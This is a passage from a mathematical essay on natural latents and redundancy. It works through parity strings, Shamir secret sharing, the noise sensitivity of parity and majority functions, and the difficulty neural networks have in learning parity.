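| The whole string | n − 1 | 0 | n − 2 | 0 |

Adding bits to the latent one by one brings it no closer to satisfying mediation until only one bit is missing. When two are missing, each still determines the other given the latent.

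### No smaller latent mediates

Any latent Λ that explains the dependence among the bits must carry at least n − 1 bits of information. Suppose Λ makes the bits independent, and take any value λ that it can have. If some bit could still be either 0 or 1 given λ, then by independence both values could occur alongside the same setting of the other bits. One of the two resulting strings would have an odd number of 1s, which the source never produces. So λ determines every bit. Since this holds for every value of Λ, the latent determines the whole string, which itself carries n − 1 bits.

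Allowing a small mediation error barely reduces the information a latent must carry. Let h = H(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) be the uncertainty about the string given Λ. Any n − 1 bits determine the string, so h is at most the sum of their conditional entropies given Λ. Averaging this bound over the choice of omitted bit shows that all n conditional entropies sum to at least nh/(n − 1). The mediation error is that sum minus h, so it is at least h/(n − 1). A latent with a mediation error of ε must therefore carry at least (1 − ε)(n − 1) bits. For a 1,000-bit string and an error of 0.01 bits, that is 989 bits.

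A parity system of n bits needs a mediator of n − 1 bits, and no system of n bits needs more. Any n − 1 of the bits form a mediator, because the one remaining bit has nothing left to be correlated with. A mediator must carry at least as much information as the dual total correlation, the quantity subtracted from the total correlation to get the O-information. *Maximizing Multivariate Information with Error-Correcting Codes* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2018) describes parity as the distribution that maximises the dual total correlation for binary variables, with a value of 3 bits for four variables. For the XOR system the value is 2 bits. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) points out that this shouldn't be read as an amount of synergy, since the two inputs together carry only 1 bit about the output.

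The least information a mediator can carry is Wyner's common information, extended from two variables to many. *Wyner's Common Information* (2013) proves that adding variables never lowers this quantity, and notes that the name suggests the opposite. Parity is an extreme example. The first n − 1 bits are independent, so their common information is 0, and adding the last bit raises it to n − 1 bits.

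*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) describes a network in which a sender has one link that two receivers share. Wyner's measure is the least that the shared link can carry when the sender conveys both variables using no more total bits than their joint entropy. Suppose instead that there are n receivers, and each needs one bit of an even-parity string. Sending each bit privately would take n bits. The parity rule makes one of those bits unnecessary, but to save it the sender would have to broadcast the whole string to everyone. If the n bits were copies of one another, a single broadcast bit would replace all n private ones.

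These results assume that each bit is a separate part. If someone merges X₁ and X₂ in an XOR triple, the parts are (X₁, X₂) and X₃. Each part determines X₃, because X₃ is the XOR of the other two bits, so X₃ is an exact natural latent. But merging X₂ with X₃ instead makes X₁ the latent, and X₁ is independent of X₃. The latent therefore depends on which bits one merges. Merging works better for the biased die, where it doesn't matter which rolls go into which batch.

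### Redrawing the bits

Under Wentworth's earlier definition, redundant information is whatever remains after single parts are repeatedly redrawn. In an even-parity string, the other n − 1 bits determine the one being redrawn, so the string never changes and I(X⁰; X^∞) is n − 1 bits. All the information in the string is therefore redundant. For independent bits, no information remains once every bit has been redrawn.

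Redrawing two bits at a time reverses the result. The other n − 2 bits determine only whether the two are the same or different, so half the time both keep their values and half the time both flip. Repeated flips can turn any even string into any other. If one chooses the pair at random each time, each redraw multiplies a bit's correlation with its starting value by 1 − 2/n. For n = 1,000, the correlation is below 1% after about 2,300 redraws, and in the long run I(X⁰; X^∞) is 0. Copies are far more durable, since one could redraw 999 out of 1,000 at once and recover them all from the one left. Redrawing several parts at a time, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would therefore distinguish copying from parity, and two at a time is enough.

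Redrawing single bits preserves the string only if the parity rule has no exceptions. Suppose the source breaks the rule with a small probability e. Each redraw then has probability e of producing the wrong bit. The next redraw will almost certainly make the parity even again, but because the procedure chooses where to redraw at random, it usually does so by flipping a different bit, which leaves two bits flipped. These errors occur about once every 1/e redraws, and scrambling the string takes a number of errors proportional to n, so the starting state is lost after on the order of n/e redraws. More precisely, each bit's correlation with its starting value decays with a time constant of about n/(4e) redraws, which is 250,000 for n = 1,000 and e = 0.001.

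A full pass over the system takes n redraws, so the string lasts for about 1/(4e) passes, which is 250 in this example and doesn't increase with n. In the infinitely large systems that Wentworth has in mind, the length of his stick would survive any number of rounds of redrawing, but the parity string would survive only if e were exactly 0.

A reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* proposed a similar system with a little slack in the rule: 100 whole numbers up to a million, chosen at random and rerolled until their sum leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by a million. The reply was that this system probably has no natural latent, which is correct for exact latents. Any 99 of the numbers leave two possible values for the last one, so you can get from any possible set of numbers to any other by changing one number at a time. This means that only a constant is even weakly redundant, and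 a constant leaves nearly 19 bits of dependence unexplained. Yet the full list of numbers mediates perfectly and misses weak redundancy by just 1 bit, out of nearly 2,000 bits in the list. The full list would be an exact natural latent without the slack, and with the slack it still qualifies if the conditions allow an error of 1 bit.

The newer procedure in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, which redraws all the parts at once, also returns an even-parity string unchanged, so its output is the whole string. That output has a strong redundancy error of n − 2 bits, whereas a constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of 1 bit. Only the first error grows with the number of parts, so the multiple in Wentworth and Lorell's error bound can't stay fixed as parts are added. A bad result from the procedure is therefore weaker evidence that no good latent exists when the system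 has many parts.

### A guarantee of translation

The main argument for insisting on the redundancy conditions, even though they handle parity awkwardly, concerns translation between agents. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents, Λ_A and Λ_B, each of which must satisfy mediation. Alice wants to be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. They prove that she can be certain of this exactly when her latent is a natural latent.

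The proof is short. To show that a natural latent is enough, take the inequality used for strong redundancy and condition everything on Λ_B. Conditioning can only reduce the last two terms, so:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁) + H(Λ_A | X₂)

The first term on the right is Bob's mediation error, and the other two are Alice's redundancy errors. If all three are 0, Bob's latent determines Alice's, and if they are small, it nearly does. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information-Theoretic Terms* gives a proof of this kind, while Wentworth and Lorell's original uses diagrams.

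The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. X₁ is itself a mediator between X₁ and X₂, since knowing X₁ leaves no uncertainty about it for X₂ to reduce, and the same argument applies to X₂. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so each part must determine it, as the condition requires.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the median of the first. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the theorem implies that someone who thinks in terms of the bias can determine Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits.

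*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* extends the argument to a spreadsheet with n columns. Bob can use all the columns but one as his latent, since the remaining column has no other column to be correlated with. Alice's latent must then be recoverable from any n − 1 columns, so the argument requires weak rather than strong redundancy.

### What the guarantee implies for parity

For independent bits, Bob can make perfect predictions without a latent. Alice may find parity interesting, but she can't assume that his model includes it.

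For even-parity strings, the two-part theorem gives the same answer if the parts are any two of the bits, since those are independent. If all n bits are parts, every exact mediator determines the whole string. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whether hers is the whole string, the parity of its first half or any other function of the bits. This guarantee holds only because Bob's latent has to encode the whole string.

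This guarantee is also very sensitive to error. If Bob drops his latent, his mediation error is 1 bit, and his model is missing all n − 1 of Alice's bits. If his mediation error is ε, his latent can leave up to ε(n − 1) bits of the string undetermined. Wentworth and Lorell warn that their error bounds for many parts grow with the number of parts, which is one reason they prefer to merge parts into a few large ones. For parity, the error really can grow this way, so no better proof could remove the growth.

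The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions. Someone who believes the bits are independent and someone who knows the parity rule agree about every set of n − 1 bits and disagree only about complete strings. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* acknowledges a loophole of this general kind, in which arguably small differences between two agents' predictions can lead to large failures of the theorems, and adds that the agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment. Here the experiment would have to use complete strings, because strings with one bit missing would favour neither view, however many there were. Twenty complete strings, all with even parity, would favour the parity rule by about a million to one.

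Another gap concerns latents that the parts don't determine, even approximately. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that nothing is lost by ignoring these latents, but they later reported a fatal flaw in the proof, and the problem is still open. The parity result holds either way, because even under the looser redundancy conditions that allow such latents, a strongly redundant latent carries at most 2ε bits about an even-parity string.

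Agents may still share a concept that lacks the guarantee. The theorem covers every Bob who satisfies mediation, including one who uses half of the raw data as his latent, and few real agents are likely to do that. Another commenter in the *Maybe Insensitive Functions* thread objected that some natural concepts may not be natural latents, even if all natural latents are natural concepts. Two agents might share the concept of parity because someone taught it to them, or because they face the same task with the same memory limits.

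Wentworth and Lorell's own argument for convergence supports this in one case. They expect a system to represent natural latents when it has to predict some observations from others through a narrow channel, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the prediction possible. Suppose two agents read an even-parity string from left to right and have to predict its last bit. At each point, they need to remember only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. That bit is an exact natural latent between what they have read and what is still to come, so two agents with little memory would probably both track it. An agent that read the same bits in a different order would track the parities of different sets of bits.

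## What does secret sharing show about reading a whole from a small sample?

A secret sharing scheme turns a secret into parts, called shares, so that some groups of shares determine the secret and others reveal nothing about it. Cryptographers have built schemes for every threshold between copying, where any one share is enough, and parity, where an observer needs all of them.

Shamir designed the best-known scheme to protect cryptographic keys (*How to Share a Secret*, 1979). An owner who keeps a key in one place may lose it, and one who keeps several copies gives thieves more chances to steal it. If the scheme splits the key into 2k − 1 shares, any k of which recover it, the owner can lose k − 1 shares and still recover the key, while a thief who steals k − 1 shares learns nothing about it.

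### Hiding a number in a polynomial

Two points determine a straight line, three determine a quadratic, and k determine a polynomial of degree k − 1 or less. To let any k shares recover a secret, a dealer chooses a random polynomial of degree k − 1 or less whose value at 0 is the secret, then hands out its values at 1, 2, 3 and so on as the shares. The arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than both the secret and the number of shares, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p.

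Suppose the secret is 7, p is 11, and any three of five shares should recover the secret. The dealer picks two random coefficients, say 3 and 5, which gives f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x².

| x | 7 + 3x + 5x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 4 |
| 2 | 33 | 0 |
| 3 | 61 | 6 |
| 4 | 99 | 0 |
| 5 | 147 | 4 |

For the first three shares, the recovery formula is f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). This gives 12 − 0 + 6 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. Other sets of three shares need different multipliers, so people who pool their shares have to know which share is which.

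Someone who has only the first two shares, 4 and 0, can work out that the secret is the third share plus 1. But the third share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, and so is the secret. If the secret were 1, for example, the polynomial 1 + x + 2x² would have produced the same two shares. Exactly one polynomial fits each possible secret, and all 11 polynomials are equally likely. The same argument works for any k − 1 shares.

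### Between copying and parity

Let the shares be the parts and the secret be the proposed latent, with every secret equally likely. If k is at least 2, a single share reveals nothing about the secret, so the secret fails strong redundancy by its full entropy, 3.46 bits in the example. If k is less than n, any n − 1 shares determine the secret, so weak redundancy holds exactly. Weak redundancy only requires that the secret be recoverable after losing one share, but here an observer can lose up to n − k shares and still recover it.

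Copying and parity are special cases of the scheme. When k = 1, the polynomial is a constant and every share is a copy of the secret. When k = n − 1, a single constraint links all the shares, as in an even-parity string but with digits modulo p instead of bits. In general, the n shares contain k random digits and satisfy n − k constraints. Their total correlation is n − k digits and their O-information is n − 2k digits.

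The O-information is therefore positive whenever fewer than half the shares are enough to recover the secret. With 1,000 shares and a threshold of 20, it is 960 digits, close to the 998 digits for 1,000 copies. By this measure the system is highly redundant, even though any 20 of the shares are mutually independent.

### A condition between strong and weak redundancy

Wentworth considered a condition between strong and weak redundancy in his reply to the reader who had asked about synergy. Strong redundancy is too strict for most everyday concepts, since nobody can recognise a dog from one atom. Weak redundancy is too lenient, since a dog is usually still recognisable after far more than one atom is removed. He suggested requiring that people can recognise the concept from most random samples of, say, 2% of the parts. He hoped this would imply something like mediation, where the distribution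 of the parts, given the latent, splits into simple factors. The error would shrink as the required sample got smaller.

He also raised an objection to his own suggestion. XOR constructions can encode information so that any 2% of the parts recover it, while smaller samples, including single parts, carry none. But he believed that these constructions needed parts with exponentially large entropy, so a reasonable limit on the size of the parts might exclude them.

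### How large the parts need to be

Some XOR constructions do grow this way. Rauh (2017), in *Secret Sharing and Shared Information*, gives a small example with three parts, any two of which recover a secret bit S. The dealer flips three coins, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, and hands out the parts (Y₁, Y₂ ⊕ S), (Y₂, Y₃ ⊕ S) and (Y₃, Y₁ ⊕ S), where ⊕ is XOR. Any two parts contain one of the flips both on its own and combined with S, which is enough to recover S. A single part is two random bits that are independent of S.

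The usual general method is replicated sharing. The dealer creates one random piece for every group of k − 1 parts, chosen so that the XOR of all the pieces is the secret, and gives a copy of each piece to every part outside its group. Any k parts have all the pieces between them, but any k − 1 parts lack the piece made for their group. Shamir's paper begins with a mechanical version of this from a combinatorics textbook, in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist needs 252 keys.

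Each part has to store one piece for each way to choose k − 1 of the other n − 1 parts. With 1,000 parts and a threshold of 20, that is about 7 × 10³⁹ bits per part. With a million parts and a threshold of 20,000, the number of bits has more than 42,000 digits.

But the same task can be done with much smaller parts. *A Characterization of Optimal-Rate Linear Homomorphic Secret Sharing Schemes, and Applications* (2023) explains that replicated shares are universal, meaning that each part can compute its share in any other linear scheme with at least the same privacy from its replicated share alone. Replicated shares therefore hold far more than any one scheme needs. In Shamir's scheme, a share is a single number below p, and p only has to exceed the number of shares. Sixteen bits per share are enough for 64,000 shares, and 20 bits, about the information in four random letters, are enough for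 a million.

The scheme is also close to the best possible. Bogdanov, Guo and Komargodski (2020), in *Threshold Secret Sharing Requires a Linear-Size Alphabet*, prove that each part needs at least log₂(k + 1) bits if k is between 2 and n − 1, even when the secret is one bit. Joe Kilian and Noam Nisan had earlier proved a lower bound of log₂(n − k + 2) bits, which is 19.9 bits for a million parts and a threshold of 20,000. Making some parts larger than others doesn't help, because the same bounds apply to the average part size. One-bit parts can meet a threshold exactly only if it is 1, which is copying, or n, which is parity.

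So the parts must get larger as their number grows, but only logarithmically. About 90 bits each would be enough for 10²⁷ parts. Wentworth's expectation may still be right for more irregular rules about which groups can recover a secret. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the best known schemes for most such rules need exponentially large parts, though nobody has proved that this is unavoidable.

### Parts of a fixed size

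Those bounds assume a sharp threshold, where one more share takes an observer from knowing nothing about the secret to knowing all of it. *Discrepancy for Random Linear Codes* (2026) describes the usual way to make shares smaller, which is to use a ramp scheme. In a ramp scheme, any r shares recover the secret and any t reveal nothing, but samples between those sizes may reveal part of it.

*Bounds on the Threshold Gap in Secret Sharing and its Applications* (Cascudo, Cramer and Xing, 2012) proves that if a secret is split into n shares so that any t reveal nothing and any r recover it, then r − t is at least (n − t + 1)/q, where q is the number of values a share can take. If any 1% of the shares must reveal nothing and any 2% must recover the secret, each share needs more than 99 possible values, or about 6.6 bits. This minimum doesn't increase with the number of shares.

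The requirement is weaker if only single parts have to be uninformative. *Improved Bounds on the Threshold Gap in Ramp Secret Sharing* (Cascudo, Gundersen and Ruano, 2019) gives the bound r ≥ n/q + 1. To see why it holds, suppose a dealer generates one random set of shares for one secret and, independently, another set for a different secret. Since no single share reveals anything, each share has the same distribution in both sets, and the two sets agree at any given position with probability at least 1/q. On average they agree at n/q or more positions, so some pair of sets must agree at that many. Anyone who sees only those positions can't tell which secret the dealer used. The bound means that for any 2% of the parts to be enough, each part needs more than 50 possible values, or about 5.7 bits.

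However, this bound concerns the least informative sample of a given size, and Wentworth asked only that most random samples be enough. One-bit parts can meet his requirement, as the binary case of an example in the same paper shows. Suppose there are 2²⁰ parts (about a million), each with a different 20-digit binary label, along with a 20-bit secret and one additional random bit, the mask. Each part's value is the parity of the secret's digits at the positions where the part's label has a 1, flipped if the mask is 1.

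Because of the mask, each part alone is a fair coin flip that reveals nothing about the secret. The XOR of two parts cancels the mask and gives the parity of a known set of the secret's digits. Each further part typically adds another equation of this kind, and 31 randomly chosen parts determine the whole secret more than 99.9% of the time. A 2% sample has over 20,000 parts, so it almost always determines the secret. It would fail if every label in it began with 0, because those parts together reveal nothing about the secret's first digit. Only half of all parts have such labels, so a random sample is very unlikely to contain no others.

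This system meets Wentworth's condition with the smallest parts one could reasonably ask for, although two parts already reveal something. His objection involved a stricter system, in which every sample below the threshold is uninformative. *Secret Sharing with Binary Shares* (Lin, Cheraghchi and colleagues, 2018) shows that one-bit parts are enough for this too, if one accepts a tiny chance of error. For any two fractions of the parts, such as 1.9% and 2%, it constructs schemes in which any sample of the smaller size reveals essentially nothing and any sample of the larger size almost certainly recovers the secret. The errors become negligible as the number of parts grows.

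The secrecy comes from a function called an extractor, whose output stays nearly random to someone who knows only a limited number of its input bits. To share a secret, the dealer chooses a random input that the extractor maps to that secret. With the fractions 1.9% and 2%, a large system can carry about one bit of secret for every thousand parts, provided observers choose their samples in advance.

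So limiting the size of the parts won't exclude XOR constructions, and limiting the complexity of the process that creates the parts may not either. *Secret Sharing on Superconcentrator* (2023) reports Druk and Ishai's result that, for schemes with a small gap, circuits can compute the shares using a number of components proportional to the number of shares.

### What the secret fails to explain

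Wentworth also hoped that a latent that can be read from small samples would approximately satisfy mediation. Shamir's scheme is a strong counterexample. A million 20-bit shares with a threshold of 20,000 have a total correlation of 19.6 million bits. Learning the secret raises this by 20 bits, because it adds one more constraint on the polynomial.

Reducing the threshold from 2% to 1% of the shares increases the error to 19.8 million bits, so the error grows as the required sample shrinks, the opposite of what he hoped. It falls to zero only at a threshold of one share, where the shares are copies. A weaker condition would require independence only within small samples. Any k − 1 shares are independent given the secret, but they are also independent without conditioning on it, so the secret does not explain their independence.

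In the system with labelled one-bit parts, someone who knows the secret but not the mask can't predict any single part, but seeing one part would let them work out all the others. With the secret alone as the latent, the mediation error is 1,048,575 bits, the maximum for this number of one-bit parts. Adding the mask, which is a single bit, to the latent reduces the error to zero.

A better approach is to merge the parts into blocks, as with the rolls of the biased die. If each block contains at least k of Shamir's shares, every block determines the polynomial, and the polynomial determines every share, so the polynomial is an exact natural latent over the blocks. In the worked example, a sixth share would be f(6) = 7. The first three shares (4, 0, 6) and the last three (0, 4, 7) each determine 7 + 3x + 5x².

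This natural latent contains much more than the secret. In the worked example, the polynomial carries 10.4 bits, of which the secret accounts for 3.46. With a million shares in 50 blocks, it carries 400,000 bits, of which the secret accounts for 20. Nothing in the shares marks f(0) as the secret. Any block also determines f(7), which is 9, and the coefficient of x², which is 5. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a variant that puts the secret in the coefficient of the highest power. Holders of the shares know which value to compute only because somebody has told them the scheme, as Rauh's definition assumes.

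Blocks slightly too small to recover the secret can have a natural latent that carries no information about it. In the worked example, suppose the first two shares form one block and the next two form another. For every polynomial the dealer could have chosen, 2f(1) + 5f(2) equals 5f(3) + 2f(4) modulo 11, and here both equal 8. The two blocks are independent given this number, so it is an exact natural latent, but it reveals nothing about the secret. An observer who looked for natural latents without knowing the threshold could find this one and miss the secret.

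*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, a post that builds on Wentworth's work, tries to handle such cases by combining synergy with redundancy. For every set of variables, its procedure finds a synergistic variable, which carries as much information as possible about the whole set and none about any smaller subset. It then looks for redundancy among these variables. The post tests this on Shamir's scheme and argues that every group of k shares would give the same synergistic variable, so the procedure would combine them into one abstraction.

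This seems right if one already knows which variable to look for. But the first three shares of the worked example also determine f(4), which is independent of any two of them and carries as much information as f(0). So f(4) fits the definition equally well, even though it is just another share. A commenter on the post suggests a simpler approach: define redundancy directly over groups of parts and let the groups overlap. For Shamir's scheme, this avoids choosing among f(0), f(4) and the rest, because the information common to all groups of k shares is the whole polynomial.

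### Who knows what

In a perfect secret sharing scheme, each group of shares either determines the secret or reveals nothing about it. Rauh uses these schemes to test Williams and Beer's partial information decomposition. The possible rules about which groups can recover a secret correspond one to one with the amounts in the decomposition. With three sources, for example, one amount measures the information that any two sources provide together but no single source provides, and the three-part XOR scheme above contains only this kind of information. Rauh proves from Williams and Beer's axioms that each perfect scheme has just one nonzero amount, the one that matches its rule.

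With more than one secret, a seemingly natural assumption leads to a contradiction. The assumption is that, when the secrets are independent, the information common to some groups consists of exactly the secrets that every group can recover. This would let us build a system with any desired set of non-negative amounts of information by combining independent schemes. But it also implies that two independent coin flips have no redundancy about the pair of them, which leads to the same contradiction as in the XOR triple.

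Rauh calculates the size of the contradiction. The decomposition already assigns 3 bits to a system that has only 2, so the amount available only from pairs has to be −1 bit. Chicharro and Panzeri had objected that the example relies on an exact relation among the bits, and that such cases require removing some of the amounts. Rauh replies that the relation is no longer exact if X₃ is occasionally wrong. If the amounts vary continuously with the probabilities, a small enough error rate still leaves the pairs-only amount negative.

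One could assign different values to combined secrets, but then the decomposition would no longer describe who knows what. One could also accept negative amounts and interpret them as misleading information. Rauh doubts this interpretation, because correct information can lead to a bad decision in a single case but can't make decisions worse on average.

Rauh thinks adding new amounts to the decomposition is more promising, based on a distinction between shared and redundant information. Several variables share information if each contains it. The XOR triple takes three bits to write down but has only two bits of content, so one bit is redundant, yet none of the three variables contains that bit. No amount in the current decomposition measures this kind of redundancy, and Rauh leaves open whether adding one would remove the negative amounts.

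Secret sharing shows how large this kind of redundancy can be. A million of Shamir's shares with a 2% threshold take 20 million bits to write down but have only 400,000 bits of content, so they are 98% redundant in the engineering sense. Lin and colleagues point out that the scheme amounts to a Reed–Solomon code, a standard way to protect data against loss. Weak redundancy covers all of this content, including the 20-bit secret and every other function of the polynomial, whereas strong redundancy, which covers only shared information, excludes it.

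## Can an observer with missing data, noise or limited computation use parity?

In Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, anyone with enough shares can recover the secret if the shares are exact and they know the scheme. Most observers have gaps and errors in their data, and they often have to work out the rule for themselves. Gaps and errors make a long parity unusable for every observer, while the difficulty of learning a parity depends much more on the learning method.

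### Missing inputs

Wentworth argues in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* that nearly all functions are useless to an observer who lacks a few of their inputs. His argument starts from the chaotic motion of a gas but doesn't depend on physics. For example, a function with a million input bits and one output bit could be chosen by flipping a coin for every possible input. If an observer knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits, the unknown bits have 2⁵⁰ possible settings, about 10¹⁵, each with an output decided by a separate coin flip. The proportion of 1s among those outputs will typically differ from one half by only 15 parts in a billion. The known bits therefore provide about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits of information about the output, and each further unknown bit halves that amount.

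So a concept that people can use despite missing data must be an unusual function. Wentworth suggests that a good description of the insensitive functions might also describe natural concepts.

Parity is even less tolerant of missing data than a random function. An observer missing one input bit still has, on average, half a bit of information about a random function's output, because half the time the missing bit makes no difference, but has no information about the parity. A majority vote is much more tolerant. Someone who counts a million random votes with 50 missing will call the result correctly about 99.8% of the time.

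The usual measure of this is average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all settings of the inputs.

| Function of a million bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| The first bit alone | 1 |
| Majority | about 800 |
| A random function | about 500,000 |
| Parity | 1,000,000 |

Wentworth's count can mislead, though, because it doesn't show how common sensitive functions are among those that short programs can compute. Those functions are a tiny minority of all functions, but they include parity. A full table for a random function of a million bits would have 2^1,000,000 entries, so nobody will ever use one.

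The argument also assumes that some inputs are unknown, which is safe for the atoms in a gas but not for a file on a computer. Engineers add parity bits to computer memory because a single flipped bit always changes the parity.

### Noisy inputs

An observer may have a reading of every bit, but with occasional errors. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of notes from lectures by Ryan O'Donnell, calculates the effect on parity. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity of n bits is their product. If each reading is independently wrong with probability e, the correlation between a bit and its reading is 1 − 2e. Because the errors are independent, these correlations multiply, so the correlation between the true parity and the parity of the readings is (1 − 2e)ⁿ.

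The sign of the margin decides a majority vote. With many voters, the true margin and the margin in the readings approximately follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 1 − 2e. By Sheppard's formula, the chance that they have opposite signs is arccos(1 − 2e)/π. The correlation between the true and apparent winners is therefore (2/π) arcsin(1 − 2e), which doesn't depend on n.

| Error rate per bit | Parity of 100 bits | Parity of 1,000 bits | Majority of many bits |
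|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.000000002 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.0000000002 | about 10⁻⁹⁷ | 0.59 |

An observer who reads 100 bits, each with a 1% chance of error, gets the parity right 57% of the time and the majority right about 94% of the time. The observer misreads one bit on average. Any odd number of errors reverses the parity, but an error changes the majority only if the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

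If the original bits were fair and independent, each remains separately uncertain given its reading, and the parity of the readings is the best available estimate of the original parity. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could not get a better estimate from the same readings.

If the observer can read each of the 100 bits three times, with independent errors, and take the majority, the error rate per bit falls from 1% to about 0.03%. The correlation for the parity then rises from 0.13 to 0.94. But this works by making every bit redundant, so a parity is usable despite noise if each of its inputs is available in several copies.

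Wentworth recalls that, in some specific sense, the least sensitive functions are voting functions, which give each input a weight and check whether the total is positive. The mathematics mostly supports this. The most stable function under noise is a "dictatorship", which copies a single input (*Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics*, 2017). A dictatorship is a voting function with all the weight on one input. If no single input may have much influence, the most stable function is the simple majority. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz, 2008) proved this result, previously a conjecture called "Majority Is Stablest".

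Weighted votes are also stable, however many voters there are. Peres's bound in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* implies that when errors are rare, they are at most about 1.25 times as likely to change the outcome of a weighted vote, whatever its weights, as the outcome of a simple majority vote with many voters.

The answer depends on the measure. Among functions in which an extra "yes" vote can never turn the result from yes to no, majority has the highest average sensitivity, as O'Donnell's notes show, although at 800 out of a million it is still far below parity's. Concepts that survive both missing data and noise seem likely to usually resemble weighted votes, with many weak clues and none of them essential. The bias of a coin is one example.

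### Finding the relevant bits

Now suppose the data are complete and exact, but the observer doesn't know which bits matter. The observer sees random strings of n bits, each labelled with the parity of the same k bits, and has to identify those k bits.

A sample of 110 labelled strings is almost always enough to identify which 50 of 100 bits determine the label, because there are about 10²⁹ possible choices and each string rules out about half of the wrong ones. Finding the right choice is still difficult. Most search methods start with a guess and improve it, but here they can't detect when a guess is partly correct. Any two different parities are uncorrelated over random strings (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*), so a guess with 49 of the 50 bits right predicts the labels no better than a coin flip.

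This defeats any learner that sees only averages over the data, which computer scientists call a statistical-query algorithm. It can query the average of any quantity computable from a labelled string, and it receives an answer with a small error. For any quantity with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the different parities add up to at most 1, so at most a million parities can have a correlation above 0.001 with it. If the error can be as large as 0.001, an answer indistinguishable from zero rules out at most a million of the 10²⁹ candidates, so the learner may need 10²³ queries. For small k, the number of queries grows roughly as nᵏ.

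Most training of neural networks relies on averages of this kind. At each step, the training procedure computes a gradient, which is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to reduce its average error fastest. If the target is a long parity, the gradient is almost the same whichever bits are relevant. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a version of this for finite sets of examples. When k grows in proportion to n, a method that receives slightly inaccurate gradients can't do appreciably better than guessing within a certain polynomial number of steps. (The proof lets an adversary choose the inaccuracies, so it describes a worst case.)

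### Elimination, and what noise does to it

A learner who can combine individual examples has a much easier task. Each labelled string is an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and suppose there are three bits and three examples:

| String | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

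Adding the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the label is the parity of the first and third bits. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine the answer more than 99.9% of the time. The calculation takes on the order of a million simple steps, compared with the 10²³ questions above.

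The hardness theorem therefore applies only to learning from averaged signals, so it doesn't cover every neural network. Kim and Suzuki cite Abbe and Sandon's result that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates on a few examples at a time, can in principle solve parity in polynomial time.

Errors in the labels make the problem hard again, because elimination adds equations together. The label of a sum of m equations is the parity of their m labels, so if each label is wrong with probability e, the sum's correlation with the truth falls to (1 − 2e)ᵐ, as in the noise calculation. One could instead draw as many random examples as there are bits, hope that all their labels are correct, and check the solution against other examples. When 10% of labels are wrong, this works about once in 38,000 attempts for 100 bits and about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ for 1,000 bits.

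Barak and colleagues reported in 2022 that computer scientists believed learning a parity of k of n bits takes a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, even at very low noise. Cryptographers had built several schemes on this assumption. The belief concerns computing time, not information. With 10% of the labels wrong, an observer with unlimited computing power could test every possible set of bits, and would need only about twice as many examples as with error-free labels.

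### What ordinary training achieves

When k is small, networks can find the relevant bits through ordinary training. Barak and colleagues tested strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with two, three or four of them relevant, on 15 kinds of network. For every combination of settings, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. In further tests, transformers were less reliable and needed larger batches of examples.

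The error typically stayed near 50% for most of the training and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues explain that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits from the start, and training gradually amplifies this difference long before it visibly affects the error. A random search could also produce a sudden drop, but it would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting parameters, and hardly at all on the order of the examples.

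On small problems, the number of steps their networks needed grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the limit for methods that use averages. The scaling worsened as n increased. There are only 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30, so this method can feasibly find an XOR of a few features, but it cannot feasibly find a parity of 50 bits out of 100.

### Transformers and intermediate steps

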